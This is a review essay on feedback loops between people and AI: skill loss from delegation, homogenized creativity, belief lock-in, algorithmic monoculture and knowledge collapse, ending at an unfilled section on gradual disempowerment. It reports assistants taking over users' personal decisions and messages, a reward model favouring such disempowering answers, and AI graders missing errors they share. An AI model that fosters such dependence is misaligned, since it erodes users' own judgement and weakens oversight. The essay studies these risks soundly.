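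In Larooij and Törnberg's basic model, half of each user's timeline consisted of popular posts from accounts the user did not follow. This is a simple form of engagement ranking, so their description of these problems as arising without recommendation algorithms is not quite true of that model. Their chronological version, which showed these posts in order of time, is a better test. Attention became much more equal, and the most-followed user had 56 followers on average instead of 203. But users still followed their own party just as strongly, and the link between partisanship and influence grew stronger.

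In this simulation, ranking by popularity caused much of the inequality but was not necessary for political separation. This is consistent with the X experiment, which used random assignment to show that a real algorithm changed which accounts people followed. Users may sort themselves by party without an algorithm, and an algorithm may still push them further in a particular direction. Both explanations also attribute the lasting effect to who follows whom, so if either is right, switching off the ranking would leave much of the problem in place.

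The simulation measured who followed and reposted whom, but did not test whether anyone's opinions changed. Larooij and Törnberg found similar patterns with three different language models, so a quirk of one model is less likely to explain them. But all such models are trained on human writing, including text from the internet, and they may exaggerate how partisans behave. If a model's portrayal of a typical Republican or Democrat is based partly on ranked social media, the simulation may reproduce the effects of ranking even when its own feed is unranked. Larooij and Törnberg warn that these models are hard to interpret and may contain social biases, and they present their results as a starting point for further research.

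*Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), which has one author from Meta, used 13,835 language-model agents to test ways of getting people to engage with verified news. When the researchers added news to the agents' feeds, engagement moved in the same direction as in a comparable study of humans, and by a similar amount relative to how much news they added. This is some evidence that simulations can help screen ideas before testing them on people. But the comparison covered only engagement with news over 20 steps, so it provides little evidence about whether agents choose whom to follow as people do, or whether their networks would develop like human ones over several years.

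## Does relying on AI make it harder to do without it?

On X, the accounts people had followed at the algorithm's suggestion could keep shaping their feeds after they switched the algorithm off. Using an AI assistant may also have a lasting effect, by weakening a person's ability to do the task alone. Delegation means handing a task or decision to an algorithm. Someone who delegates a task gets less practice at it, and if her skill declines as a result, she has more reason to delegate the next one. This is a reinforcing loop even if the software doesn't learn from her, because her own skill and reliance change.

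### What a designer can reset

*Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems* (Heydari, 2026) separates what a designer can change directly from the skills, habits of reliance and shared routines that past use has left behind. A designer can change who has access to the AI, what they see and when, and who does which task. One way to tell the two apart is to try to undo a change. A manager can stop showing her team AI suggestions before it brainstorms, but the ideas people have already seen may still anchor their thinking. A hospital can hand a task back to its doctors overnight, but that does not restore their skill at it.

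An organisation that measures only how much AI raises people's scores can miss a decline in their performance. In an example from Heydari, people score 90 with AI and 80 without it, so the benefit is 10 points. Later they score 85 with AI and 70 without it. The benefit has grown to 15 points, although both scores have fallen. Comparing the score with AI to the higher of the person's and the AI's solo scores would also hide the decline. If the AI alone scores 75 throughout, that gap is 10 points both times, because the AI's score replaces the person's as the benchmark. An organisation would notice the decline only if it tracked the scores as well as the gaps.

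Testing people without the AI shows what they can do now, but not what they would have learned if they had never used it. Someone may improve while using an assistant, but less than she would have by practicing alone. Measuring that difference requires a comparison group that worked without AI from the start.

### Two learners and one boundary

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, turn the loop between skill and delegation into a pair of equations. Let *h* be a person's skill, from 0 to 1, *p* the share of tasks she delegates, and *A* the AI's skill. Then

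rate of change of *h* = *h*(1 − *h*) × [(1 − *p*)(1 − *h*) − *cph*]

rate of change of *p* = *kp*(1 − *p*) × [(1 − *h*)² − (1 − *A*)²].

In the first equation, (1 − *p*)(1 − *h*) represents learning. She practises only on the tasks she keeps, and she has more to learn when her skill is low. The term *cph* represents forgetting, which grows with the share of tasks she delegates and the skill she has to lose, and *c* sets its strength. In the second equation, (1 − *h*)² is her expected error when she works alone and (1 − *A*)² is the AI's. She delegates more when the AI's error is smaller or her own is larger, and *k* sets how quickly she adjusts. The factors in front of the brackets keep both quantities between 0 and 1.

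If she always delegated the same share of tasks, her skill would settle at the same level wherever it started. With *c* at 2 and 30% of tasks delegated, that level is 54%. Two stable outcomes appear only when delegation responds to results. She ends up either fully skilled and delegating nothing, or delegating everything with no skill left. A curve separates the starting points that lead to each outcome. It passes through the point where her skill equals the AI's and learning exactly offsets forgetting.

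Two hypothetical learners, Ada and Bea, both have a skill of 0.5, the same as the AI's. When *c* is 2, the boundary at that skill is one third of tasks delegated. Ada delegates 30% of her tasks and Bea 40%.

- **Ada's** learning term is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 and her forgetting term is 2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.30, so she improves. She is soon better than the AI, delegates less and practises more.
- **Bea's** learning term is 0.30 and her forgetting term is 0.40, so she gets worse. The AI is soon better than she is, so she delegates more and practises less.

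With *k* at 3, Ada has a skill of about 57% after five units of time and delegates 22% of her tasks, while Bea has a skill of about 36% and delegates 64%. After ten units, Ada's skill is nearly 75% and Bea's is just over 10%. Bea made no obvious mistake, since the AI was outperforming her whenever she began delegating more.

If the AI's skill is 0.8 instead of 0.5, a learner whose own skill is 0.8 or less ends up with low skill if her delegated share starts above 11%. Ada and Bea both do. A learner in this model starts to delegate less only once she outperforms the AI, and a better AI is harder to overtake. The better AI also looks beneficial for longer, because a learner practising alone takes longer to match it. Starting from a skill of 0.4, she needs 0.7 units of time to reach 0.5, but 5.1 units to reach 0.8. A short trial could therefore make the stronger AI look better for a learner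 even if it left her less skilled in the long run.

The share of work that people can safely delegate to AI is also lower for beginners, so an amount that is safe for an expert can leave a novice unable to do without it. A learner who practises alone first may be able to delegate later without losing the skill.

Some of these conclusions depend heavily on the model's assumptions. In the model, anyone who practises enough becomes perfect, and so can eventually overtake the AI. If the AI were better than any human could become, delegating everything would give the best results, and people would lose independence rather than quality. The model also assumes that people decide how much to delegate only by comparing results, although some keep practising because they enjoy the task or take pride in it. The low-skill outcome, a skill of exactly zero, is also unrealistic. When Huang and Vishnoi let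 people learn from the AI's answers, that outcome rose above zero, but there were still two outcomes.

The low-skill outcome is also reversible. If someone takes the AI away, *p* falls to zero and skill grows again, taking about 5.6 units of time to go from 1% to 50% under the same equations. Bea's skill stays low only while the AI is available and she keeps choosing whichever option gives better immediate results. But recovery is too slow to help much if she has to do the task soon after losing the AI.

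Huang and Vishnoi have not fitted the model to data from real people, and their example of how to do so uses invented data. They do make two predictions that would count against the model if they proved false. Among people who start with equal skill, those who rely on AI more at first should end up less skilled, and with stronger AI this should happen at lower levels of reliance.

### What people can do when the AI is gone

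Several studies have tested how people perform after an AI is taken away. Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran a field experiment in high-school mathematics in which some students practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chat interface and others with a tutoring version that gave hints based on teachers' guidance. Students with the ordinary interface did better than the control group during practice, but after four 90-minute sessions they scored 17% lower than that group on an exam without AI.

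The tutoring version reduced this harm, but later papers disagree about how much. Liu and colleagues call the effect partial, Heydari says the tutor "largely mitigated" the penalty, and a third paper says it eliminated the decline. Both versions used the same underlying model, so the interface mattered on all three accounts. The students were still learning the material, so they may have learned less, and the experiment does not show that they lost skills they once had.

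A 2025 study of endoscopists comes closer to measuring a loss, because the doctors were already experienced. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that 19 doctors performed without AI before and after about 12 weeks of using it to help find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The detection rate without AI fell by 21% in relative terms, so a doctor who used to find adenomas in 30 of every 100 patients would now find them in about 24. But the study was small, and the doctors weren't randomly assigned to use AI, so a change in their patients or workload could explain some of the decline.

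*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence. In its first experiment, online participants solved 12 fraction problems. A randomly assigned group had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already loaded with each solution, so they could get the answer just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People who had used the AI solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of giving up.

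The true gap was probably smaller. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the AI could pass by copying its answers. They excluded 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, so more of the weakest participants remained in the AI group.

The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone without AI first. It also gave the control group a sidebar that disappeared when the AI did, so the change on the screen could not explain the result. Among 585 people, the AI group solved 71% of the final problems and the control group 77%. The AI group skipped 10% and the control group 7%, a difference that chance could explain. The better-designed experiment therefore still found harm to performance, but the gap was 6 percentage points instead of 17, and the evidence that people gave up more was weaker.

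How people used the AI seemed to matter.

| Group in the second experiment | Final problems solved | Final problems skipped |
|---|---|---|
| Asked the AI mainly for answers (61% of the AI group) | 65% | 13% |
| Asked for hints or clarification (27%) | 76% | 5% |
| Said they did not use the AI (12%) | 89% | 7% |
| Control group | 77% | 7% |

The groups had done about equally well on the first test, which makes the comparison more convincing. But participants chose how to use the AI, and those who ignored it did better than the control group, which had no AI. Access to an AI they didn't use is unlikely to have improved their fractions. People who turned down easy answers were probably more motivated, which would also explain some of the gap between those who asked for hints and those who asked for answers.

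Liu and colleagues report a similar pattern for reading comprehension. All of their experiments took about 15 minutes, pay did not depend on the answers, and participants did the final problems immediately after losing access to the AI. The experiments may have measured a temporary drop in effort more than a change in skill. However, Barcaui (2025) found that undergraduates who had used AI for coursework still did worse afterwards, which is some evidence that the effect can last. Shen and Tamkin's 2026 trial of programmers learning a new software library is also relevant to how AI affects learning, but its sample was small.

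Together, these studies provide good evidence that people who let an AI do a task learn less from it, at least over short periods. They provide much less evidence about the loop. To test it, researchers would have to follow people for months while they choose how much to delegate, and check whether those whose skill falls then delegate more. None of these studies shows that equally skilled people end up in two separate groups, as Ada and Bea do.

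### The "enrichment paradox"

*The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) presents a more alarming model, in which human skill collapses suddenly once AI becomes good enough. Its equations are much like Huang and Vishnoi's, but add social pressure, so people delegate more when others do. The name comes from ecology, where a richer food supply for prey can destabilise the balance between prey and predators.

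Park and colleagues simulated 100 people at different levels of AI capability, where 1 means the AI is as good as a human expert. Average human skill stayed above 0.80 when AI capability was below 0.80, but was 0.59 at a capability of 0.85 and 0.16 at 0.90. They conclude that AI capability has a critical threshold near 0.85, and estimate from exam and coding benchmarks that GPT-4 reached it in 2023.

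The threshold of 0.85 may reflect the simulated people's starting skill, which is about 0.8. People in the model delegate more when the AI is better than they are, and an AI at 0.85 is just good enough to give most of them a clear reason to delegate. Park and colleagues tested whether the threshold moved when they changed the rates of learning and forgetting, the social pressure and other settings, but they did not vary starting skill in these tests. The basic equations, which leave out random variation between people, have a stable high-skill outcome for any AI below 1. The 0.85 threshold is therefore a property of this simulation, and there is little reason to expect the same threshold in a real profession.

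The claim that the collapse is practically irreversible is weaker still. Park and colleagues write that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover, and that going from no skill to half of full skill would take about 2,000 units of time with all AI removed. Solving their equation with their own settings gives about 92 units, and another test in the same paper gives 78. They seem to have calculated the larger figure without accounting for how recovery speeds up as skill returns. Someone who delegated everything would take about 146 units to fall from 80% skill to 1%. In this model, then, people who stop using the AI can regain a skill at least as fast as they lose it.

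Park and colleagues present school test scores as their main evidence. They fitted the model to 102 mathematics scores from 15 countries in PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, between 2003 and 2022. The model explained 94.6% of the variation in scores with only three parameters, and a standard measure that penalises extra parameters favoured it over simpler curves. This sounds impressive, but there are several problems with it:

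- The scores end in 2022, so they contain almost no information about chatbots. The model uses the share of people with internet access in place of the share of tasks delegated to AI, but someone can be online without delegating any mathematics.
- Park and colleagues supplied the internet figures from outside the model. The fit therefore tests whether scores fell as internet use rose, but not whether lower skill leads people to delegate more, which is the step that produces the threshold.
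- Much of the variation is between countries whose scores were already far apart in 2003. An equation for change over time needs a starting score for each country, and these don't seem to count towards the three parameters. The rival exponential curve has 16 parameters because it needs a separate starting level for each country.
- Curriculum changes, migration, poverty and, in the last round, the pandemic could also have affected scores.

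Park and colleagues acknowledge that these data cannot establish a cause. They also say that the evidence supports the model's rates of forgetting but not its two outcomes or its threshold, which they call a hypothesis. Even the rates are rough, since for pilots they treat a 38% failure rate on a simulator test of awareness as a 38% loss of skill. The model is a reason to run longer studies but not a sound basis for deciding how capable an AI should be.

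### Handing over judgement

The experiments involve tasks with right answers. When people ask an assistant what to say to a partner or whether a friend has treated them badly, they also delegate a judgement about their own values. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, the chat service of the AI company Anthropic, using software that summarises and rates conversations without showing them to people. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic.

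The researchers searched conversations for three kinds of "disempowerment potential". A conversation has it if it could distort a user's picture of reality, if she leaves a moral judgement to the AI, or if she leaves it a decision or action that depends on her values. They mostly measured potential because a transcript rarely shows what a user really values or what she did next.

The most common severe risk, that the AI would distort a user's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health. In one pattern, users asked what to write to a romantic partner, received complete messages with emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait, and came back for the next message, sometimes for 50 to 100 exchanges. Some users later regretted sending messages the AI had drafted, with comments such as "it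 wasn't me".

In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a thumbs-up more often than average. AI companies use human ratings in training, so if people reward an assistant for making their decisions, it could learn to make more of them, creating another reinforcing loop. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model used to score answers in Anthropic-style training. Although it was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses, it sometimes scored the more disempowering answer higher.

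The ratings do not show that users were harmed or deceived. A thumbs-up records how someone felt before they knew how the message would be received, and people who rate conversations may differ from those who don't. Sharma and colleagues also suggest that people may have a lasting wish to defer to someone else, which is not always a mistake. They found that the patterns became more common in rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but could not tell whether the assistant had changed, users had come to trust it more, or different people were giving ratings. Because they studied single conversations, they could not test whether anyone became less able to write to a partner without help.

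### When a lost skill matters

The main counterargument is that people have always given up skills when better tools arrived, and have usually gained from it. Sharma and colleagues do not consider someone disempowered if she has GPS but can no longer navigate by the stars, because she can still see her situation accurately and act on her values. Delegation can also free time for more valuable work. Heydari describes a Swedish breast-cancer screening trial in which AI reduced the work of reading scans by 44% and screening found a similar number of cancers. People who do less of a task may also become better at supervising it.

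Park and colleagues tried to test this reply by adding a second skill to their model. When people used the time AI saved them to practice the second skill, their average skill rose slightly above where it would have been without AI. Once the AI was good at both tasks, both skills collapsed. But the collapse follows almost directly from the assumptions, since people in the model neglect whatever the AI does well and have no third skill to move to. We therefore can't learn from the model whether real people would find a third skill.

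The reply works well for a tool that is reliable, easy to check and easy to replace. It begins to fail when people have to catch the AI's mistakes, because checking a task often takes some of the same skill as doing it. Suppose an AI gets 5% of cases wrong. A reviewer who catches 80% of the mistakes lets through errors in 1% of all cases. If her skill fades and she catches only 20%, she lets through errors in 4%, so four times as many reach the public although the AI is as accurate as before. The organisation may not notice, because the mistakes she misses do not appear in its records as mistakes.

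Giving reviewers more information does not always help. Heydari cites research in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendations but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. Interfaces that made people think harder reduced this overreliance but took more effort to use. He also cites a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did better than people alone but, on average, worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. Keeping a person in charge is therefore not enough to make the combination safer.

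The reply also fails when someone needs to contest what the AI has produced. Sharma and colleagues imagine a person who wants to protect a local forest but has little time, so she asks an AI to write her comment to the planning authority. To correct a comment that misrepresents her position, she must read it closely and still be able to put her own view into words. The refused loan applicant, or an adviser helping her, also needs enough skill to challenge the lender's decision.

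People sometimes have to do without an AI service, for example when it fails, its price rises or its owner withdraws it. They may also choose to stop using it because they no longer trust it. Whether they can manage depends on whether they can regain the skill in the time they have. An office can spend a month relearning how to write its own reports, but a hospital cannot postpone emergency surgery while its surgeons practise. Being able to leave also helps people who stay, because customers who could manage without a service are in a stronger position to object to its terms.

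Not everyone needs to keep every skill. Most patients cannot read a scan and lose nothing by relying on a doctor who can. But someone has to be able to read it without the AI, and new doctors can learn to do so only by practising on cases the AI could have handled.

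## What happens when many people rely on the same few systems?

A person who relies on an AI assistant may lose some of her own skill. When many people rely on the same assistant, they can also become more alike in what they try, even if each of them gets better results.

Suppose ten research teams are looking for a treatment for the same disease. Each team picks its own approach and has a 30% chance of success, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7^10, or 97%. An assistant recommends an approach with a 60% chance of working, and if it fails for one team, it fails for every team that uses it. If all ten teams follow the advice, each doubles its own chance of success, but the chance that anyone finds a treatment falls to 60%. If five teams follow it and five keep their own approaches, the chance is 93%. But a team that keeps its own approach has half the chance of success it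 would have if it followed the advice, so no team has much reason to do so.

If ten teams each used a different assistant, and the assistants gave equally good advice but failed independently, at least one team would almost certainly succeed, so the problem comes from shared failures rather than the quality of the advice.

### Better stories that are more alike

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence adventure story for young readers. They randomly assigned the writers to work without AI, with the option of one plot idea from GPT-4, or with the option of up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had been offered AI.

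| Change compared with writers without AI | One idea | Up to five ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness (suitable for the audience and publishable) | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to other stories in the same group, from 0 to 100 | +0.87 points | +0.72 points |

The less creative writers gained the most. Five ideas from GPT-4 brought their stories up to the level of those by the most creative writers, who gained little. The writers' stories also moved towards the plots GPT-4 had suggested, which helps explain why they became more alike.

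Wan and Kalman (2025), in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, describe the larger effect as a 10.7% rise in similarity. In the original paper, the increase is 10.7% of the 8.1-point range among stories written without AI. The effect is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is smaller than the percentage suggests.

Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, because each writer has a reason to use the AI even though stories as a whole become less varied. Their experiment had only one round, so it could not show whether writers would use AI more over time.

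Later studies mostly found an effect in the same direction. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) combined six experiments with 1,017 participants and found that working with AI reduced the diversity of ideas by 0.86 standard deviations (95% interval 0.40 to 1.33). The results varied a lot between experiments, and without one outlier the estimate was 0.66. There is similar evidence outside writing. According to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), a study of 52,000 chess players found that AI feedback improved their play but led them towards the same openings.

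*Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2026) examines how the loss of diversity grows as more people use the same AI. It defines diversity as the average difference between two randomly chosen answers. If a share *x* of people use the AI, both answers come from AI users with probability *x*², and both come from people working alone with probability (1 − *x*)². Otherwise, one answer comes from each group.

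Suppose two AI users' answers differ by 0.2 on average, and any other pair's answers differ by 0.6. If a share *x* of people use AI, diversity, measured as the average difference across all pairs, is 0.6 − 0.4*x*². Diversity barely falls as adoption rises from zero to 10%, from 0.600 to 0.596, but it falls from 0.276 to 0.200 as adoption rises from 90% to 100%. A company that tested an assistant with a tenth of its staff could therefore see better work and almost no loss of variety.

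In their experiment, Nguyen and colleagues asked people to write short stories and to come up with creative hypotheses about, for example, why the stars might be disappearing one by one. People working alone suggested a passing cloud, aliens draining the stars' energy, and an artist erasing an illusion. Three answers from the AI all involved dark matter. Copying the AI's answers improved quality the most but also reduced diversity the most. When people edited the AI's draft or wrote a draft for it to finish, the results were more diverse than when they copied, but still less diverse than the work of people working alone.

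*The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025) reports a contrary result from an experiment that ran for many rounds. Networks of both people and AI began with about as much diversity as networks of only people, but gained the most over time and finished with the highest diversity. Networks of only AI started high and declined. AI may therefore add variety when it is one contributor among many and people keep changing what it produces. However, Nguyen and colleagues cite a study in which people's work remained more alike after they lost access to AI.

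### The lock-in hypothesis

Plot ideas from an AI can make writers' stories more alike even if the AI never learns from the writers. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) suggests that a full feedback loop, in which people and a language model learn from each other, could lead a population to settle on false beliefs that new evidence can no longer change.

Their mathematical model has one AI and a group of people who all want to estimate the same unknown number. Each round has three steps:

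1. Each person takes a new measurement, which contains some random error.
2. She combines her own measurements with the AI's latest estimate. Her trust in the AI, λ₂, sets how much its evidence counts. At 1 she treats it as equal to her own, and at 0.1 she counts a tenth of it.
3. The AI combines everyone's latest estimates, with a trust of λ₁ in each person, and reports the result back to them.

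People and the AI combine their estimates incorrectly. The AI's estimate already includes each person's earlier measurements, but the person treats it as independent evidence and so counts her measurements again. The AI then makes the same mistake with her new estimate.

In a group of 100 people, each trip through the AI and back multiplies the weight of a measurement across the group by

*r* = 100 × λ₁ × λ₂.

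If *r* is 1.1, the group counts a new measurement once, then another 1.1 times after the first round trip, another 1.21 times after the second, and so on. After 50 round trips, it has counted that measurement about 1,280 times, compared with about 19 times for a measurement from ten round trips ago and once for a new one. The group becomes more and more certain, but its certainty rests mainly on its earliest measurements, which have a permanent effect, as early draws do in the Pólya urn.

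If *r* is 0.9, the group never counts any measurement more than ten times. It is still overconfident, but new measurements eventually outweigh the old ones and its estimate approaches the truth. Qiu and colleagues prove that the estimates reach the true value with certainty when *r* is 1 or less, and with probability zero when it is above 1. For 100 people, trust just above 0.1 in both directions is enough to raise *r* above 1. However, Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight in a larger group, so *r* does not necessarily grow with the number of users.

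"False" in this proof only means not exactly right. If 100 people make independent errors, the average of just their first measurements may be very close to the truth. The danger is greater if they start with a shared bias, or if the true answer later changes, because the group is too confident to correct itself.

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. They used a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, to play 100 people with opinions on a topic from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, such as whether population decline will benefit future generations. The same model played an authority that summarised everyone's opinions back to them. On all four topics, the simulated people converged near one end of the range of opinion.

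The convergence is not very surprising, because the researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence. The extreme outcomes are harder to explain. On one topic, opinions started balanced around the middle of a scale from 0 to 1 and ended near 0.9, whereas averaging would have kept them near the middle. The language model's own tendencies may have caused the shift, so the result is weak evidence about people.

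### What the chat logs show

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over about a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on nearby branches. They counted diversity as high if two randomly chosen concepts were usually far apart in the tree. The main analysis covered concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

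They tested two predictions. The first was that users' concepts would become less diverse over time. This happened among people using GPT-4, but diversity rose among people using GPT-3.5. The second was that the trend in diversity would turn downwards whenever the website switched to a new version of a model, since new versions are trained on newer human data. On the main measure, this happened at all three switches they could study.

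They then followed the most active 1% of users to check whether the same individuals had changed. Diversity fell on all six measures after new versions arrived, but only two of the declines were statistically significant.

Qiu and colleagues say these results "partially" support their hypothesis. Besides the conflicting trend for GPT-3.5, they could not rule out other changes that happened around the same dates, and they do not know why diversity fell. A new version might be better at certain tasks, for example, so people would bring it more of those tasks without changing their beliefs. Three switches are also a very small sample. The logs record what people typed to a chatbot, which does not establish that they hold a false belief, let alone that they can no longer give it up. Qiu and colleagues suggest experiments that randomly alter a chatbot's answers, which would be a much better test.

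### Two employers and one ranking

Organisations can also come to rely on the same system, which researchers call algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of growing a single crop. The usual worry is that one unexpected shock will harm all of them at once. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that a shared algorithm can lead to worse decisions even without such a shock, and even when it is more accurate than the people it replaces.

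In a simplified version of their model, two employers each hire one person from the same three applicants. One applicant, Maya, is excellent and the other two are ordinary. The employers choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked applicant still available. Each employer's own recruiters rank Maya first half the time and last otherwise, independently of the other's recruiters. An algorithm ranks her first 70% of the time and last otherwise, but it gives both employers the same ranking.

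The table shows an employer's chance of hiring Maya.

| Employer's method | Rival uses recruiters | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 37.5% | 32.5% |
| Algorithm | 52.5% | 35% |

Each employer does better with the algorithm, whatever its rival does. But if both use it, each has a 35% chance of hiring Maya, compared with 37.5% if both had kept their recruiters, and the chance that either hires her falls from 75% to 70%. When the employers share a ranking, the second repeats the first's mistakes, whereas a separate recruiter might have noticed an applicant the first overlooked.

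Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two fairly general conditions, there is always an algorithm that is more accurate than the recruiters but still produces this trap. But not every shared algorithm does. If the algorithm in this example ranked Maya first 80% of the time, the employers together would do better with it than with their recruiters.

The effect on Maya may be more serious than the effect on employers. Suppose there are ten employers and plenty of ordinary applicants. If each employer has its own recruiters, the chance that all ten overlook her is about 0.1%. If they share the algorithm, it is still 30%. She can still apply to all ten, but nine of those applications add nothing to her chances, so most of her opportunities have become, in Sen's terms, merely formal.

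Other models find less overall harm. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on how much value a hiring market of this kind can lose, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. Peng and Garg find that it can even help applicants on average, because about as many people find jobs and those the algorithm favours can choose among several offers. These overall and average results do not mean that people rejected by every employer are better off.

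### Different models, similar mistakes

Employers could try to avoid monoculture by buying from different AI companies, but this works only if the companies' models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do, using more than 350 language models. In one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. In another set, which covered more models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

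People and models can both be expected to share some errors, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. It is more worrying that the more accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If this continues, a buyer who chooses a more accurate model will also get one whose errors are more like those of other buyers' models.

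Similar errors also make it harder for one AI to check another. When Kim and colleagues used a model to grade other models' answers, it overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

They then simulated a job market with real CVs, in which each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When 20 employers all used the same model, 75% of applicants got no interviews. When each employer instead picked a model at random, about 20% got none. That was far fewer, but still well above the 0.3% expected if the rankings had been unrelated.

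However, that last figure is not a sensible target. All the employers had the same job description, and some applicants may have been unsuitable. Good human recruiters would also have agreed about many of the applicants. The simulation shows that different models often reject the same people, but not how many of those rejections are mistakes.

### Knowledge collapse

People who rely on shared systems may also stop producing the knowledge that everyone needs. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, present a mathematical model of this problem in a working paper that has not been peer-reviewed. It makes four main assumptions:

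- Good decisions need both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as a patient's symptoms. Knowledge of the case is useless without general knowledge.
- When people make an effort to learn about their own case, they also add a little to the general knowledge that everyone shares. They ignore this benefit to others when deciding how hard to try.
- AI gives advice about the particular case, so people have less reason to make the effort themselves. In the basic model, it adds nothing to general knowledge.
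- General knowledge goes out of date as the world changes.

If *X* is the stock of general knowledge, *n* is what people add in one period and *s* is how fast the world changes, the stock in the next period is

1 / (1/(*X* + *n*) + *s*).

Suppose that *s* is 0.25 and people add 2 each period. A stock of 2 then stays at 2, because the new knowledge replaces what goes out of date. If AI leads people to add only 1, the stock falls to 1.71 in the next period and would eventually settle at 1.56 if they kept adding 1. But general knowledge makes learning about one's own case more worthwhile, so as the stock falls, people put less effort into learning and add even less, which creates a reinforcing loop.

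Whether the loop ends in collapse depends on how strongly effort responds to its rewards. Acemoglu and colleagues measure this as an elasticity, roughly the percentage change in effort when its reward changes by 1%. If the elasticity is below 4, general knowledge tends toward a single long-run level. More accurate AI lowers that level, but knowledge doesn't collapse as long as the AI's accuracy is finite. If the elasticity is above 4, knowledge can either settle at a high level or collapse to none, depending on where it starts. More accurate AI widens the range of starting points that lead to collapse, and beyond a certain accuracy they all do. An elasticity of 4 is a strong response, since a 10% cut in the reward would reduce effort by about 34%.

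In both cases, more accurate AI eventually makes people worse off, although moderate accuracy may help them. In the model, better ways of pooling what people learn always help, because they make each person's effort more useful to everyone else.

The evidence for the first steps of this loop is suggestive. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research showing that activity on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, fell as people turned to AI. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), a critique of the model, puts the decline in public knowledge sharing there at 25%. Each programmer may get a faster answer from an AI assistant, but the answer stays in a private conversation, where others can't find or correct it. The amount of new knowledge lost is less clear, since many of the missing questions may have been routine.

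The critique accepts that this harm to shared knowledge is credible but disputes that it must end in catastrophe. It notes that nobody has measured the elasticity on which the collapse depends, and that earlier technologies prompted similar alarms. It also questions the assumption that AI cannot produce general knowledge. This objection is serious because Acemoglu and colleagues themselves mention AI's role in designing new proteins. In an extension of their model, AI generates some general knowledge without human effort, and the worst outcome is a low level of knowledge instead of none.

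### Restoring variety

If an assistant makes people's work alike by giving them similar suggestions, more varied suggestions should reduce the similarity. Wan and Kalman tested this by repeating Doshi and Hauser's story experiment with one main change. They created ten AI "personas" with different backgrounds, interests and styles of thinking, and used each to generate 30 plots. On a similarity scale from 0 to 100, plots from different personas averaged 83, compared with 91 for plots generated from the original prompt. People who received the personas' plots wrote stories about as varied as those of people without AI.

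Nguyen and colleagues also found that using a mix of models and personas, and letting people develop ideas with the AI in smaller steps, preserved more diversity. The loss of variety therefore depends partly on how companies set up their assistants. An individual user has little reason to fix this loss, since she sees only her own story and may be happy with it.

When a question has a right answer that most people don't know, varied suggestions are less useful, and a shared system can help by spreading knowledge that only a few people have. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models groups that each know about a different topic, such as fishers who know the local waters and farmers who know the soil. If a separate AI for each topic learns from the group that understands it, everyone in the model learns more about every topic than they would without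 AI.

A single AI that learns from everyone about everything does not have this advantage. It mixes the fishers' knowledge of the sea with the farmers' guesses, some of which came from the AI itself. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* shows that replacing the specialised systems with a single global one makes learning worse on at least one topic. If the AI retrains too quickly on what people currently believe, no way of weighting the groups reliably improves what they learn.

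## Could these loops add up to a lasting loss of human influence?

People harmed by an algorithm can often turn to another institution for help. Chicago dropped its list of people to watch after lawsuits and public pressure, and a borrower refused by one bank can try another or complain to a regulator. Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that AI could give such institutions less and less reason to respond to people, until people could no longer regain their influence. The lock-in hypothesis concerned false beliefs, but under this one people might understand their situation and still be unable to change it.

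### The argument in four premises

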